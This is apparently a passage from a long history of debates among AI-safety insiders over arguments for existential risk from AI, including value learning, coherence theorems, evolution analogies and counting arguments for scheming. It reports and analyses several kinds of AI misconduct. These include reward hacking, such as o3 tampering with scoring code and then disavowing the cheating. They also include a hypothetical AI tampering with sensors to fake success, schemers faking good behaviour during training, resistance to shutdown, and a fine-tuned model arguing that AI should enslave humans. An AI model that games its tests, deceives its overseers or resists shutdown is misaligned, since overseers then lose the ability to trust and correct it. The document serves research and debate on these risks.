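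Someone who agreed with all of that still thought it missed Grace's point. She had claimed that learned models of faces leave nothing important out, not that a discriminator could withstand a determined search. This reader also doubted that safe AI requires a score that nothing can fool. Human judgement may not meet that standard either. Another commenter guessed that a picture designed to excite one person's face-recognition circuits as much as possible would look monstrous, and somebody else answered that cartoonists already exaggerate faces without making them monstrous.

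Grace's comparison is a good answer to Yudkowsky's example of an AI that lacks boredom, but it gives much less reason to trust a learned score once a powerful system starts searching for ways to raise it.

### Small errors everywhere and a large error somewhere

Jenner and Treutlein put the matter mathematically. Let *U*(*s*) be the true value of a state of the world *s*, and let *U*′(*s*) be the proxy, the value that the AI has learned to give it. Suppose the proxy is never wrong by more than some small amount ε in any state. Call the truly best state *s*\* and the proxy's favourite *s*′. Then:

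1. *U*(*s*′) ≥ *U*′(*s*′) − ε, because the proxy overrates its favourite by at most ε.
2. *U*′(*s*′) ≥ *U*′(*s*\*), because the proxy ranks its favourite at least as high as any other state.
3. *U*′(*s*\*) ≥ *U*(*s*\*) − ε, because the proxy underrates the best state by at most ε.

Putting these together gives *U*(*s*′) ≥ *U*(*s*\*) − 2ε, so an AI that maximises the proxy loses at most 2ε. If the best possible state is worth 100 and the proxy is always within 1 of the truth, the AI will reach a state worth at least 98. Jenner and Treutlein accepted that Grace was right about errors of this kind, and they thought her examples of ordinary moral disagreement between people mostly fit it.

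But the proof requires the proxy to be nearly right in every state, and training can only show that it is nearly right in the states people have checked. Suppose there are a million possible states. In 999,999 of them, the true value is between 0 and 100, and the proxy is within 1 of it. In the remaining state, the AI has tampered with every camera and sensor so that a disaster looks wonderful to the people watching. The true value of that state is −1,000, but its proxy value is 150.

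By most measures this is an excellent proxy. Its average error is at most about 1.001, and a test on 1,000 randomly chosen states has a 0.1 per cent chance of including the bad one. Yet an AI that picks the state with the highest score will always pick the disaster, because no other state scores more than 101. If the best state is worth 100, the AI loses 1,100. The theorem still holds, but the largest error is now 1,150, so it only limits the loss to 2,300.

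The same numbers help to explain what people in the thread meant by optimisation pressure. Suppose the AI looks at only some of the states, which it draws at random without repeats, and then picks the one with the highest proxy score:

| States the AI compares | Chance that it picks the disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

Sampling a face is like the top row, and Soares's maximally face-like image is like the bottom row. A limited search may be a good tradeoff. If the ordinary states are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best of 1,000 is worth about 99.9 on average, and the one the proxy picks is worth at most 2 less, unless the 1,000 include the disaster. This arithmetic favours Grace's supporters, but it depends on good states being common and disasters rare. An AI asked to cure a disease that no human scientist has been able to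 cure must find one of very few good plans, which takes a great deal of search. Tampering with the sensors may also be one of the easier ways to get a high score.

Jenner and Treutlein took the tampering example from the Alignment Research Center's report on eliciting latent knowledge, or getting an AI to reveal what it knows. They chose it because more data of the same kind would not help. If people reward whatever looks good on their screens, a convincing fake earns the same reward as a real success. An AI that perfectly predicted people's answers to every question about their preferences would still be unsafe if it maximised those answers. Grace had treated the limited number of training examples as a main source of error, but Jenner and Treutlein thought this was the lesser problem.

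A commenter under their reply disagreed, and was more worried that AI would have too few examples to learn human preferences properly, but acknowledged that this view was unpopular. One of the two authors answered that bigger models should find it easier to produce things people approve of, and that if they failed, people would probably notice and could hold the system back. The commenter replied that people might not get good enough at noticing such failures in time, and that companies were already releasing models without being able to tell whether they were aligned.

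Grace had asked for an example of a value system that is very close to a human one but still disastrous. A reader suggested that the people who train the AI might be negative utilitarians, who think only reducing suffering matters. Their AI would want to cure diseases, like everybody else, until it was powerful enough to end suffering by killing everyone. Few people hold that view, so this failure is unlikely. But the example answers Grace's question, because two moral theories can agree about nearly every choice people face today and disagree completely about one that only a very powerful AI would have.

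### Faces people recognise and futures they do not

In his recorded conversation with Fernandez, Erdil objected that humans are almost perfect at recognising faces but much worse at recognising good futures, or plans that would lead to them. If everybody agrees that a picture looks like a human face, it does, and there is no further fact for them to be wrong about. But an AI that learns from human judgements will learn to recognise what people recognise as good, and some futures that look good to people may be awful. This objection does not depend on how image generators work.

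The most serious problem with Grace's comparison is that human approval of a future is only a proxy for success, and more data only produces a more accurate copy of that proxy. With faces, approval is almost the same thing as success, so training on it aims at the right target. Jenner and Treutlein made the related point that computer-generated portraits show AI can produce more examples of something that is already plentiful, but nobody has examples of superhuman achievement for it to copy.

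Erdil's objection is weaker if people can judge an AI's work as it goes along. A patient who can't tell a good medical theory from a bad one may still notice whether a treatment works. People might also use other AIs to check a plan, but this helps only if those AIs are honest. The objection matters most for large plans whose effects can't be undone by the time they show up.

One of Grace's supporters suggested that an AI might not need to know human values. It could instead aim to increase people's power to do whatever they want, because power helps with nearly every goal. The suggestion tries to make good use of the same fact that leads the basic case to expect conflict with AI. It avoids some of the difficulty of describing a good future, but somebody would still have to tell the AI what counts as a person having more options. A sceptic in the thread doubted that such a concept would survive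 heavy optimisation.

### What Yudkowsky had predicted

Some readers thought the discussion of faces was irrelevant. They wrote that a superintelligent AI would obviously understand human values, just as it would understand chemistry, and that the danger was that it would not care about those values. One reader had been explaining this about once every two weeks for a decade and was frustrated to hear anyone credit the idea to the deep-learning era. Another blamed the phrase "learn human values", which some people use to mean understanding them and others use to mean having them.

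Grace's supporters replied that the old argument had been partly about timing. A superintelligent AI might well understand people perfectly, but its makers had to give it a goal earlier, while it was still weak enough to change. They would have to choose a cruder goal if the AI could not yet grasp anything as complicated as human values. This part of the problem is therefore easier than it used to look if AIs can grasp those values that early.

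Both sides then went back to Yudkowsky's paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, which discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to have AIs learn what makes people happy from signs such as their facial expressions. Yudkowsky warned that such an AI could fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Grace's supporters took this as a prediction that the AI would learn the wrong concept. Yudkowsky's defenders thought he meant that the AI could know its makers had meant something more than smiles and still pursue smiles.

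One commenter had found a less ambiguous passage in Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Magical Categories*. In it, Yudkowsky mocked the idea of making a chess program by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves. "Back in the 1950s it was believed that AI might be that simple," he wrote, adding that it had turned out not to be. The commenter pointed out that this is basically how DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. The match is not exact, because AlphaZero also searches ahead through possible moves. Still, the passage is good evidence that Yudkowsky underestimated at the time what neural networks could learn from examples, though it is no evidence that he expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people.

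### Barnett's argument about GPT-4

The dispute resumed after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4. Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), that Yudkowsky, Soares and their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger should now think alignment was easier than they had believed. He said at the start that he was not claiming MIRI had expected AI to be ignorant of human values.

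Barnett focused on what he called the value identification problem, which lies between understanding values and caring about them. To solve it, people need a function they can use to find out how good any outcome is. An AI's private understanding is not enough, because the AI might lie or keep quiet. Barnett thought MIRI had expected both creating such a function and getting an AI to care about it to be hard. He argued that GPT-4 had brought the first task within reach, since it usually gave sensible answers to moral questions and did what users meant instead of what they literally said. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a later model whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's.

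As evidence of MIRI's earlier view, Barnett cited a 2017 talk in which Soares used a scene from Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps going until the room floods. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instructions left out many things he cared about. A year earlier, Soares had written, "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task."

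Barnett's footnotes also contain the best evidence for the other side. MIRI warned in its 2017 research agenda that it was not enough to build a system "smart enough to figure out the intended goals", because the system also had to pursue them. It gave the example that people use contraceptives even though they understand that natural selection gave them a liking for sex because it led to children. But in the same passage, MIRI called writing down an operator's full intentions "implausible if not impossible" and proposed that AI should learn them from data, as it learns to recognise cats. MIRI therefore distinguished understanding from caring well before GPT-4, but it also treated describing the goal as a serious problem in its own right, as Barnett claimed.

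Barnett suspected that MIRI had expected machines to master language only shortly before they became dangerous, too late for anyone to use that skill for alignment. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised another user's remark that controlling the Earth was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Bensinger confirmed that he and Yudkowsky had not expected anything like GPT-4's command of language so early.

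Yudkowsky replied under Barnett's post that he had never thought, at any point since 1996, that a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He thought Barnett had missed a step in the argument. He said the complexity of human wishes matters because somebody has to get that detail into the AI's preferences, and nobody knows a reliable way to give an AI even a simple goal. In his view, getting the detail into the AI's predictions helps with this only as much as good ball bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky was arguing against a claim that Barnett had explicitly disowned.

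A third person tried to identify the disagreement. They argued that if human values are complicated, an AI is very unlikely to end up with them by chance, but a programmer can now describe those values very briefly by telling the AI to ask GPT what is good. Barnett accepted this as a fair summary of his side. Someone objected that a programmer could just as briefly tell an AI to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers, and nobody thinks that solves alignment. Others disliked the comparison because a stranger on the phone would be much slower than the AI and would know little about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and share its knowledge of the world.

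Critics and supporters also seemed to mean different things by "human values". Barnett meant the judgements ordinary people make when asked. According to one commenter, MIRI meant what people would want after they had learned and reflected far more than anyone has. Another commenter agreed that GPT-4 was pretty good at moral judgement but thought a good outcome required something much better. Barnett replied that this was a higher standard than MIRI's essays had set. In *AGI ruin*, for instance, Yudkowsky had asked only for an AI that would almost certainly not kill everyone.

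Barnett was largely right about the history. Bensinger conceded in a comment on the post that MIRI should have been more explicit about how much depends on what an AI ends up wanting, even when its makers have described the right goal. The practical value of Barnett's point is less certain. A model that judges familiar outcomes as well as an ordinary person could still be badly wrong about the strange outcome that a powerful optimiser picks. If the model shares people's weaknesses in judging the future, Erdil's objection also applies to it.

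### Does training shape what an AI wants?

The disagreement then came down to why good preferences should be harder to give an AI than accurate beliefs. Bensinger answered that "reality 'bites back'" against false beliefs. An AI that reasons badly about chemistry will probably reason badly about economics too, so training on almost any difficult task will help to correct it. But an AI that cares less about human welfare need not be any worse at chemistry. General ability therefore does not bring good preferences with it, and somebody has to aim for them directly.

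A user called 1a3orn replied that developers control what training punishes. If half the examples reward an AI for treating people well, training will penalise bad behaviour as much as factual errors. Bensinger asked readers to imagine an AI that its makers train to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe, but that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. If it believes making diamonds is the best way to reach its own goal, it will behave just like an AI that loves diamonds, so nothing in its behaviour will cause training to change it. 1a3orn was not persuaded, because he thought that in practice feedback gets more precise as an AI improves, so an AI that has learned not to lie can go on to learn the rare cases in which lying is right. He saw no particular reason for AIs to move away from the goals that training rewards.

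Bensinger's example shows that good behaviour in training cannot prove that an AI has good goals, but not that training is likely to produce an AI with a hidden love of pi. Another commenter framed the problem more usefully, arguing that an AI already has concepts for nearly everything people write about, including human values and digits of pi, by the time it is highly capable. The question is then which of these is the simplest goal that would make it do well in training, given what it already knows. Nobody in the discussion could answer that, so the dispute stayed roughly where Grace's question about impostors had left it.

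Some participants doubted that the distinction between predicting and preferring applied to GPT-4. One asked how anyone could know that it only predicted what people wanted and had no preferences of its own. Vojta Kovařík, who broadly shared MIRI's view, thought that language models already cared about people's preferences in some sense, but not robustly. He thought they might also care about other things, or stop behaving well if given more power and left to run for a long time. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could, without separate filters, make models that users could not trick into breaking their rules. This is a better test than asking a model moral questions, because it measures what the model does under pressure.

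Later experiments gave each side some support. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported that several recent models, including OpenAI's o3, had cheated on programming tasks, in some cases by tampering with the code that scored their work. When METR asked o3 about this kind of cheating, the model disavowed it. o3 could evidently identify what the testers wanted, as Barnett would expect, but it still cheated to raise its score, as MIRI had warned. The tampering was also a small real-world case of what Jenner and Treutlein had described.

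A few months earlier, Jan Betley and colleagues had trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling users about the flaws. The model then gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave humans, in answer to questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when the users in the training examples had asked for similar code for a computer security class. Yudkowsky, who with Soares published a book-length version of the case for doom that September, called the result possibly the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that a model's good qualities were linked. If so, training that reinforces some of them may strengthen the rest, and developers would not have to teach every part of human values separately. The experiment also shows the danger of such links, since a narrow set of bad examples damaged the model's behaviour in general.

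## Further insider objections, 2023 to early 2024

Grace had gone through the whole basic case, but the insiders who published objections over the next year and a half mostly examined one part of it more closely. They usually challenged the claim that training will give AI dangerous goals, and they added little to the nine gaps about AI's power.

### Sempere on which arguments people look for

In January 2023, Nuño Sempere, a forecaster and a regular on the Effective Altruism Forum, published *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*. He thought the risk was real and important, but estimates such as an 80 per cent chance of doom by 2070 made him uneasy. Like Grace, who had complained about vague terms, he distrusted long chains of reasoning built from imprecise concepts. His more original worry was about how the arguments had reached him.

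A small and clever community had spent years finding and improving arguments that AI is dangerous. No group of similar size had worked as hard on the opposing arguments, because people who find the idea silly when they first hear it move on. A fair-minded newcomer who weighs the published arguments will therefore find more and better arguments that AI is dangerous, whether or not it is. Sempere quoted a fellow forecaster who compared the situation to that of Christian apologists, who have a reply to every common objection partly because few atheists make a career of objecting.

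A simple example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose there are 20 arguments to be found for doom and 20 against, all independent, and each multiplies the odds by 1.2 in its own direction. Someone who started at even odds and knew all 40 would stay there. But if believers have found 80 per cent of their arguments and sceptics only 20 per cent of theirs, a reader meets 16 arguments for doom and 4 against. The surplus of 12 moves the reader from even odds to 1.2^12, or about 9 to 1. The reader ends up about 90 per cent sure of doom, although the full set of arguments is balanced and nobody has argued badly or dishonestly.

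To correct for this, the reader has to guess how thoroughly each side has searched. Dividing 16 by 0.8 and 4 by 0.2 gives 20 arguments on each side and restores even odds. But if the sceptics have really found half of their arguments, there are only 8 to find. The true surplus is then 20 − 8 = 12, and the reader was right to be 90 per cent sure. So Sempere's argument is a good reason to be less confident, but it doesn't determine what the probability should be. It also doesn't apply to arguments that a reader can check completely, since a proof is valid whoever went looking for it. It does apply to the arguments about AI, because readers can't check them completely.

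Sempere linked to an essay by the economist Philip Trammell about a related filter. Suppose 1,000 people start reading an argument with five steps, and at each step a fifth of the remaining readers find it implausible and stop. About 328 reach the end. Everyone who has engaged with the whole argument accepts it, though two-thirds of those who started did not. Believers may therefore be right that critics have not engaged with the arguments, but this doesn't show whether the arguments are good.

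The community had tried to pay for the missing search for counterarguments. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of up to 1.5 million dollars for essays that changed its mind about AI risk in either direction. FTX collapsed two months later, and Open Philanthropy held a smaller contest in 2023. Outside the forums, more effort may go into finding reassuring arguments than alarming ones, because companies that sell AI can afford to look for them.

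*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a forum member's outline of dozens of sceptical positions, cites a British poll that asked people why they put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 per cent. About a third said AI would not be able to defeat humanity, and about a third said it would not want to. These are roughly the doubts in parts C and B of Grace's list, respectively. But 61 per cent said that something else would destroy civilisation first. That reason is not on Grace's list, which gives some idea of what a search among insiders can miss.

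Sempere did not fill the other gaps Grace had listed. He said an insider could still list sixteen after ten years of debate because hardly anyone had made it their job to find them.

### Must an incoherent agent lose money?

The next objection was much narrower. In 2018 Shah had denied that coherence arguments show AI will have dangerous goals, but he had accepted the mathematics behind them. EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*, said in February 2023 that the mathematics did not exist. EJT is the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who wrote the post during a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety. He set out the argument he was attacking in three steps:

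1. There are theorems which state that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless one can represent it as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So one will be able to represent sufficiently advanced AI as maximising expected utility.

EJT argued that the first step is false, and that anyone could find this out by looking up the theorems that people cite:

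| Theorem | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | An agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms | Any mention of losses |
| Savage; Bolker–Jeffrey | Similar results from other axioms | Any mention of losses |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that are certain to lose | Preferences |
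| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Losses and preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination if and only if it maximises expected utility under some probabilities | A reason to expect complete and transitive preferences, which it assumes |

EJT pressed hardest on the assumption of completeness. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. He contrasted indifference with what he called a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with an extra dollar. This person has a preferential gap between the egg and the album, so their preferences are incomplete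 and can't be represented as maximising expected utility.

The usual way to show that such a person will lose out is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone worse off by their own standards. Call the egg A, the album B, and the egg minus a dollar A−. The person starts with A and swaps it for B, since they do not prefer A to B, then swaps B for A−, since they do not prefer B to A− either. They end up with A−, although they prefer A and could have kept it.

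EJT pointed out that the person need not make the second swap. They could follow a rule never to choose anything they like less than an option they have already passed up. Having given up A, they would then refuse A− and keep the album. He gave a proof that this rule never makes an agent act against its own preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last one. Such an agent does not maximise expected utility, but nobody can pump it in this way.

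#### The replies to EJT

The replies to Grace's list had mostly been friendly. This thread was more irritable, partly because EJT had added an appendix quoting more than a dozen writings that he said contained the error, including essays by Yudkowsky, Shah and Grace. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum particularly enjoyed the appendix because, if EJT was right, it showed that Yudkowsky could write with great authority and disdain and still be wrong. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that this was like announcing that there are no voting impossibility theorems because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem don't always hold. He added that Grace had been careful to write that the situations in which an incoherent agent loses might never arise. He later said that the post made some good points, but he wished it had left out the accusation that everyone had made a mistake.

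Yudkowsky offered to supply the missing theorem himself. If an agent has a gap between two goods, he wrote, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to drain its money, and the agent, having no preference, would presumably not object. EJT answered that an agent following the rule he had proposed would object. Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that was incoherent but not dominated, and complained that even a rock avoids losses, since it wants nothing. His best point, which other people developed, was that an agent is also dominated when it passes up free money, not only when someone pumps money out of it.

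Shah's reply, under the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *There are no coherence theorems*, was more constructive and included a small theorem of his own. Suppose a function states how much an agent would pay to move from any possible world to any other. If the agent would pay to move from the first world to the second and from the second to the third, and would then go back to the first without being paid, someone can lead it round this circle repeatedly and take its money each time. An agent that nobody can exploit this way therefore has no such circles. EJT accepted the theorem but said that it only rules out circles, which an agent can avoid without being a maximiser. Shah conceded that there are no coherence theorems by EJT's definition, though he thought the definition strange, and said that critics had already noticed the weak assumption. But they agreed that coherence theorems alone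 can't establish the danger from AI, because someone has to argue separately that AI will be goal-directed.

Johan Gustafsson, who had published a book of money-pump arguments in 2022, raised a philosophical objection. Under another copy of *There are no coherence theorems*, he said he had already considered rules like EJT's and rejected them. When the agent is choosing between B and A−, it can no longer have A, so he saw no reason for A to affect the choice. EJT replied that Gustafsson was asking what rationality requires, while the argument about AI is a prediction of what advanced systems will do. A system might well follow a rule that protects it, whatever philosophers think of the rule. EJT's argument was the stronger one for forecasting AI.

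The strongest reply came four months later from John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher. In 2019 he had argued that incomplete preferences could be harmless, giving the example of an agent that never trades anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy. In *Why Not Subagents?* he reported that Soares had persuaded him otherwise. Such an agent can do better, even by its original preferences, if it commits in advance to a more complete set.

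An agent with gaps in its preferences is like a committee of two members, each of whom can veto a trade. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two trades the committee is offered. Heads gives the first member 10 points and takes 1 from the second, and tails does the reverse. If they wait for the toss, one of them will veto the trade either way, and both get nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept either trade, each can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 points. Both members prefer the agreement, and a committee that keeps it behaves as if it were maximising the sum of their points. An agent with gaps can therefore pass up gains that were available to it, and it might choose to close the gaps for that reason.

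EJT replied in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that this argument applies only to one short-sighted rule, rejecting any trade that one of the agent's members dislikes. An agent that plans ahead could accept such trades without completing its preferences. He was right that the members need a good plan, not new values. But an agent that plans well will look like a maximiser in the situations it has planned for, so Wentworth's argument restores some of the pressure towards coherence that Grace described in 2021. The extent of that pressure depends on how many such trades an AI would encounter.

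Wentworth returned to the subject in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024), which proved a result for an agent that cares only about the state of the world at one final moment. This assumption excludes Shah's trick of scoring whole histories. A reader objected that the theorems support the modest claim that one can describe an AI as maximising something, but that people keep confusing this with the frightening claim that it works like a maximiser inside, or that it maximises something which gives it a reason to seize resources.

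EJT's post sharpened the first two gaps Grace had identified. She had asked how strongly anything pushes AI towards coherence, and had imagined a creature that tries to straighten out its circular preferences and fails. He described an agent with no circular preferences to straighten out, so even strong pressure towards coherence need not produce a maximiser. In *The Shutdown Problem*, published in February 2024, he built on this objection by proposing to train AI to have a preferential gap between futures in which people switch it off at different times. An AI that was merely indifferent to the time of its shutdown would resist as soon as a later time offered some small advantage. With a gap, the small advantage would not lead it to resist, just as the extra dollar does not settle the choice between the egg and the album.

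### Pope on evolution

Yudkowsky said on the *Bankless* podcast in February 2023 that AI was almost certain to end humanity. The next month Quintin Pope (2023) replied to the interview claim by claim, in order, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5 per cent, wrote partly because he had seen optimists avoid pessimists' specific arguments. He cited the economist Robin Hanson's explanation that small groups with odd beliefs develop a private language that outsiders don't bother to learn, an explanation that didn't apply to insiders like Pope.

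Pope denied that human values are too complex for deep learning to capture, repeating Grace's point about faces. His most original point was about evolution, Yudkowsky's main example of training that goes wrong. Natural selection rewarded only the spread of genes but produced people who like ice cream and use contraceptives. If AI training resembles natural selection, developers should expect an AI to want something other than what they rewarded.

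Pope argued that the two processes are different. Evolution selected genomes rather than training minds directly. Those genomes build a brain that can learn and the circuits that reward it, and each brain then learns what to want from its own experience. Ancestral humans never tasted ice cream, and people today like it because they have eaten it and their reward circuits responded. They learned to want what they were rewarded for, so this is not an example of a mind that learned one goal in training and then pursued another. Pope thought the lesson for developers was simple: "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions."

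This is a good reason not to treat evolution as a forecast, but it is weaker as advice, because the people giving the rewards can't always tell which actions are bad. As Jenner and Treutlein had pointed out, an AI that fakes a success on their screens gets rewarded for it. A defender can also apply the analogy to the training score. The circuits that make sugar pleasant were evolution's substitute for nutrition, and they stopped tracking nutrition once people could manufacture sweets. The score is likewise a substitute for what developers want, and a powerful AI would have many new ways to make the two diverge.

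In a sequel the next month, Pope considered the "sharp left turn", Soares's name for the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly spread to new areas while its good behaviour does not. People often argue for it from human history, since our ancestors changed little for a very long time and then took over the planet. Pope's explanation was that brains learn far faster than evolution does. In a 25-year generation, evolution takes one step, while a brain that adjusted itself only once a second would take nearly 800 million. For most of history, each person's learning died with them, and progress sped up once people could pass on large amounts of knowledge through language and culture. AI developers train the network itself and keep the results, so Pope saw no similar loss of learning whose end could cause a sudden jump.

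This is a fuller version of Grace's 2018 point about chimpanzees, and it supports her objection about speed. It removes one reason to expect a sudden jump but doesn't address others, such as the possibility that AI will speed up its own research.

Replies to Pope on the Effective Altruism Forum were warm. One reader without a technical background thanked him for making the other side understandable and wrote a summary for personal use. Another reader asked, under *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, what would happen if somebody deliberately rewarded an AI for bad actions. The optimistic argument does not address that case, since it is about accidents.

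On LessWrong the argument shifted to how Yudkowsky should respond to critics. He said that the post was rather long and asked Pope to choose his strongest point for a reply. Some readers were angry, and one wrote that the community often complains that critics ignore its ideas, yet Pope had engaged with them. Others thought an offer to answer one point was better than silence, and that Yudkowsky had already debated plenty of critics. Another commenter suggested that Pope was really writing for people who had heard the podcast. Grace had received a full reply within a week, and the difference was due less to the quality of the criticism than to who was expected to answer. Anyone could defend the position Grace had criticised, but Yudkowsky was expected to answer Pope himself because Pope had criticised his words.

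### Counting the goals an AI might have

Grace had left open how often training would produce an impostor, an AI that behaves well only until it can do as it likes. Joseph Carlsmith wrote a long report on that question in November 2023. He called such systems schemers, and put the chance of getting one at about 25 per cent if developers used ordinary methods to train goal-directed AI sophisticated enough to scheme.

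One reason he discussed was a counting argument. An honest AI needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because an AI that wants diamonds and one that wants digits of pi would both see that they should behave well for now. Many more possible schemers than possible honest AIs would therefore do well in training, so, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

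In February 2024, Pope and Nora Belrose, of the research group EleutherAI, attacked this argument with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A network that has learned a task properly must give the right answers to problems it has not seen, while one that has only memorised its training examples can give any answers to them. There are therefore many more ways to memorise than to learn, so by the same logic training should nearly always produce networks that memorise, a failure known as overfitting.

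They illustrated this with addition. There are 100 million ways to pair two numbers from 0 to 9,999, and 19,999 possible sums. Suppose a network is trained on about a thousand of the pairs. Among all the functions that fit those examples, the share that also gets ten particular new sums right is 1 in 19,999^10, or about 1 in 10^43. If one could predict the result of training by counting functions, no network would learn to add from a small sample of sums, but networks do.

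Belrose and Pope traced the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possibility equal probability when one has no reason to favour any. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. The chance of a schemer is a half if the only options are "schemer" and "not a schemer", but close to one if every goal is counted separately. They also doubted that an AI has a single slot which training fills with some goal. They thought a "goal" was a loose description of many learned habits, a view close to Grace's idea of weak pseudo-agents. They put the chance of scheming arising by itself at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

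#### The charge that they attacked a weak version

Defenders replied that nobody careful relied on the argument in this form. Carlsmith had distinguished a strict version from a hazy one and put more weight on the hazy one. The hazy version is only that many different goals would lead to scheming and nobody understands how training determines a model's goals, so people should take the possibility of scheming seriously. Someone can believe this without treating all goals as equally likely.

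Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had done much to develop the idea of AIs that fake good behaviour, gave a more technical reply: one should count the programs that a network could be running, not the functions from questions to answers. Far more programs compute a simple function than a complex one. If programs are 20 bits long, a function that needs only 5 bits leaves 15 free, so 2^15 = 32,768 programs compute it, while only one program computes a function that needs all 20. Counting programs therefore predicts that networks will find simple rules like addition, so the parody fails.

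This reply justifies counting as a method, but it does not show that the count favours schemers. Suppose the honest goal needs 10 of the 20 bits. That leaves 10 bits free, so 2^10 = 1,024 programs have that goal. If there are eight scheming goals that need 12 bits each, there are 8 × 2^8 = 2,048 scheming programs, twice as many as honest ones. If they need 14 bits each, there are only 8 × 2^6 = 512, half as many as honest ones. The result depends on how many bits the goals need, and nobody had done such a count for a real network or knew how to.

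So Belrose and Pope refuted the strict argument and weakened the hazy one, because anyone who uses the hazy argument now has to say something about how training selects among possible models. Their estimate of a 0.1 per cent chance of scheming does not follow. Refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it, but being 99.9 per cent sure that it won't happen requires other evidence.

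Critics of the basic case are often told that they have attacked a weak version of it, but this is not always their fault. One sceptic asked on the Effective Altruism Forum for the best single article that made a comprehensive case, in order to rebut it. A researcher who took the risk seriously replied that he knew of none that was both reasonable and up to date.

### Turner on reward and scheming

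Alex Turner of Google DeepMind published *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* a week later, in March 2024. He had written it as a memo for a retreat after reading a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay. He was an unusual critic because pessimists had often cited theorems from his doctoral work about why optimal agents tend to seek power. He now thought the field had confused ideas at its foundations. This worried him more than it would have a few years earlier, because people were in Washington asking for laws based on those ideas.

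His first example was the counting argument, which he thought gave practically no evidence that a language model would become a schemer. His second was Bostrom's claim in *Superintelligence* that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximise its reward, and that a clever enough system of this kind will seize control of the reward signal. Bostrom concluded that the method looked unpromising. Turner called this nonsense. In modern reinforcement learning, the reward is a number that determines how strongly the training program adjusts the network. If a robot tidies a room and gets a high reward, the program strengthens whatever computations led to the tidying. The robot may come to want tidy rooms, or acquire a set of tidying habits, without thinking about reward. Turner added that developers had used the method Bostrom thought unpromising to make GPT-4 helpful and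 fairly well behaved.

Turner is right about the mechanism, and it follows that an AI need not want reward just because its makers used reward to train it. But this does not show that an AI will never want reward. A system that understands how it is trained and aims at a high score will get high scores, so training will strengthen that aim if it ever appears. Some systems also plan by searching for actions with a high predicted score, as AlphaZero does in chess. The o3 model, which METR later found cheating, could have wanted the score or merely learned habits that used to earn it. Either way, the people whose tests it tampered with would have the same problem.

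Turner also limited his claim more than his title suggests. It covered models that learn from large amounts of text and then get a modest amount of training on human feedback, not systems that developers deliberately train to act on their own, and he said he was not arguing that alignment is easy. He still worried that people would turn language models into agents and give them large projects, that competition would push companies to hand over decisions to AI, and that governments would misuse it. Several readers answered that companies were bound to train agents as soon as they could, so the safe case he described would not last long. Within a year the leading companies were using reinforcement learning heavily to train models for long tasks.

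Turner had found an example of Grace's first gap, the slide from weak goal-directedness to a maximiser, in Bostrom's passage, and he explained the technical mistake behind it. Grace had hoped that customers might settle for something milder than agents, but Turner was more pessimistic.

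## How votes and editors treated insiders and outsiders, 2022 to early 2024

Grace, Pope and Turner all argued that some of the community's reasons for worrying were weak, and all three got high scores. Outsiders who made similar points got less attention and sometimes ridicule. The forums may have favoured their own members, or the members may have written better criticism.

### Grace's list in curation and the Review

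LessWrong's editors curated Grace's list. At their usual rate, they would have curated about 3 per cent of the posts published in 2022. The editor who announced the choice wrote that he disagreed with most of her arguments, or at least thought they left out major considerations already discussed on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. He curated the list anyway because taking each argument seriously had helped him develop his own picture of the risk.

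He was willing to promote an objection he did not accept. He may also have been lenient with Grace, who had admitted to doing no literature review. The moderators might have rejected a stranger who admitted the same, though few strangers could have listed sixteen relevant objections from memory.

Other regulars were glad that Grace had spoken up. Soares rejected her main points in a few lines but added "hooray again when it's potentially locally unpopular". Another commenter had held back a post for three months. It was about why people with different values mostly don't want to kill each other, and he had given up on it because he could not get the point across to people who thought any imperfection in an AI's values would be fatal. He published it after reading Grace's list.

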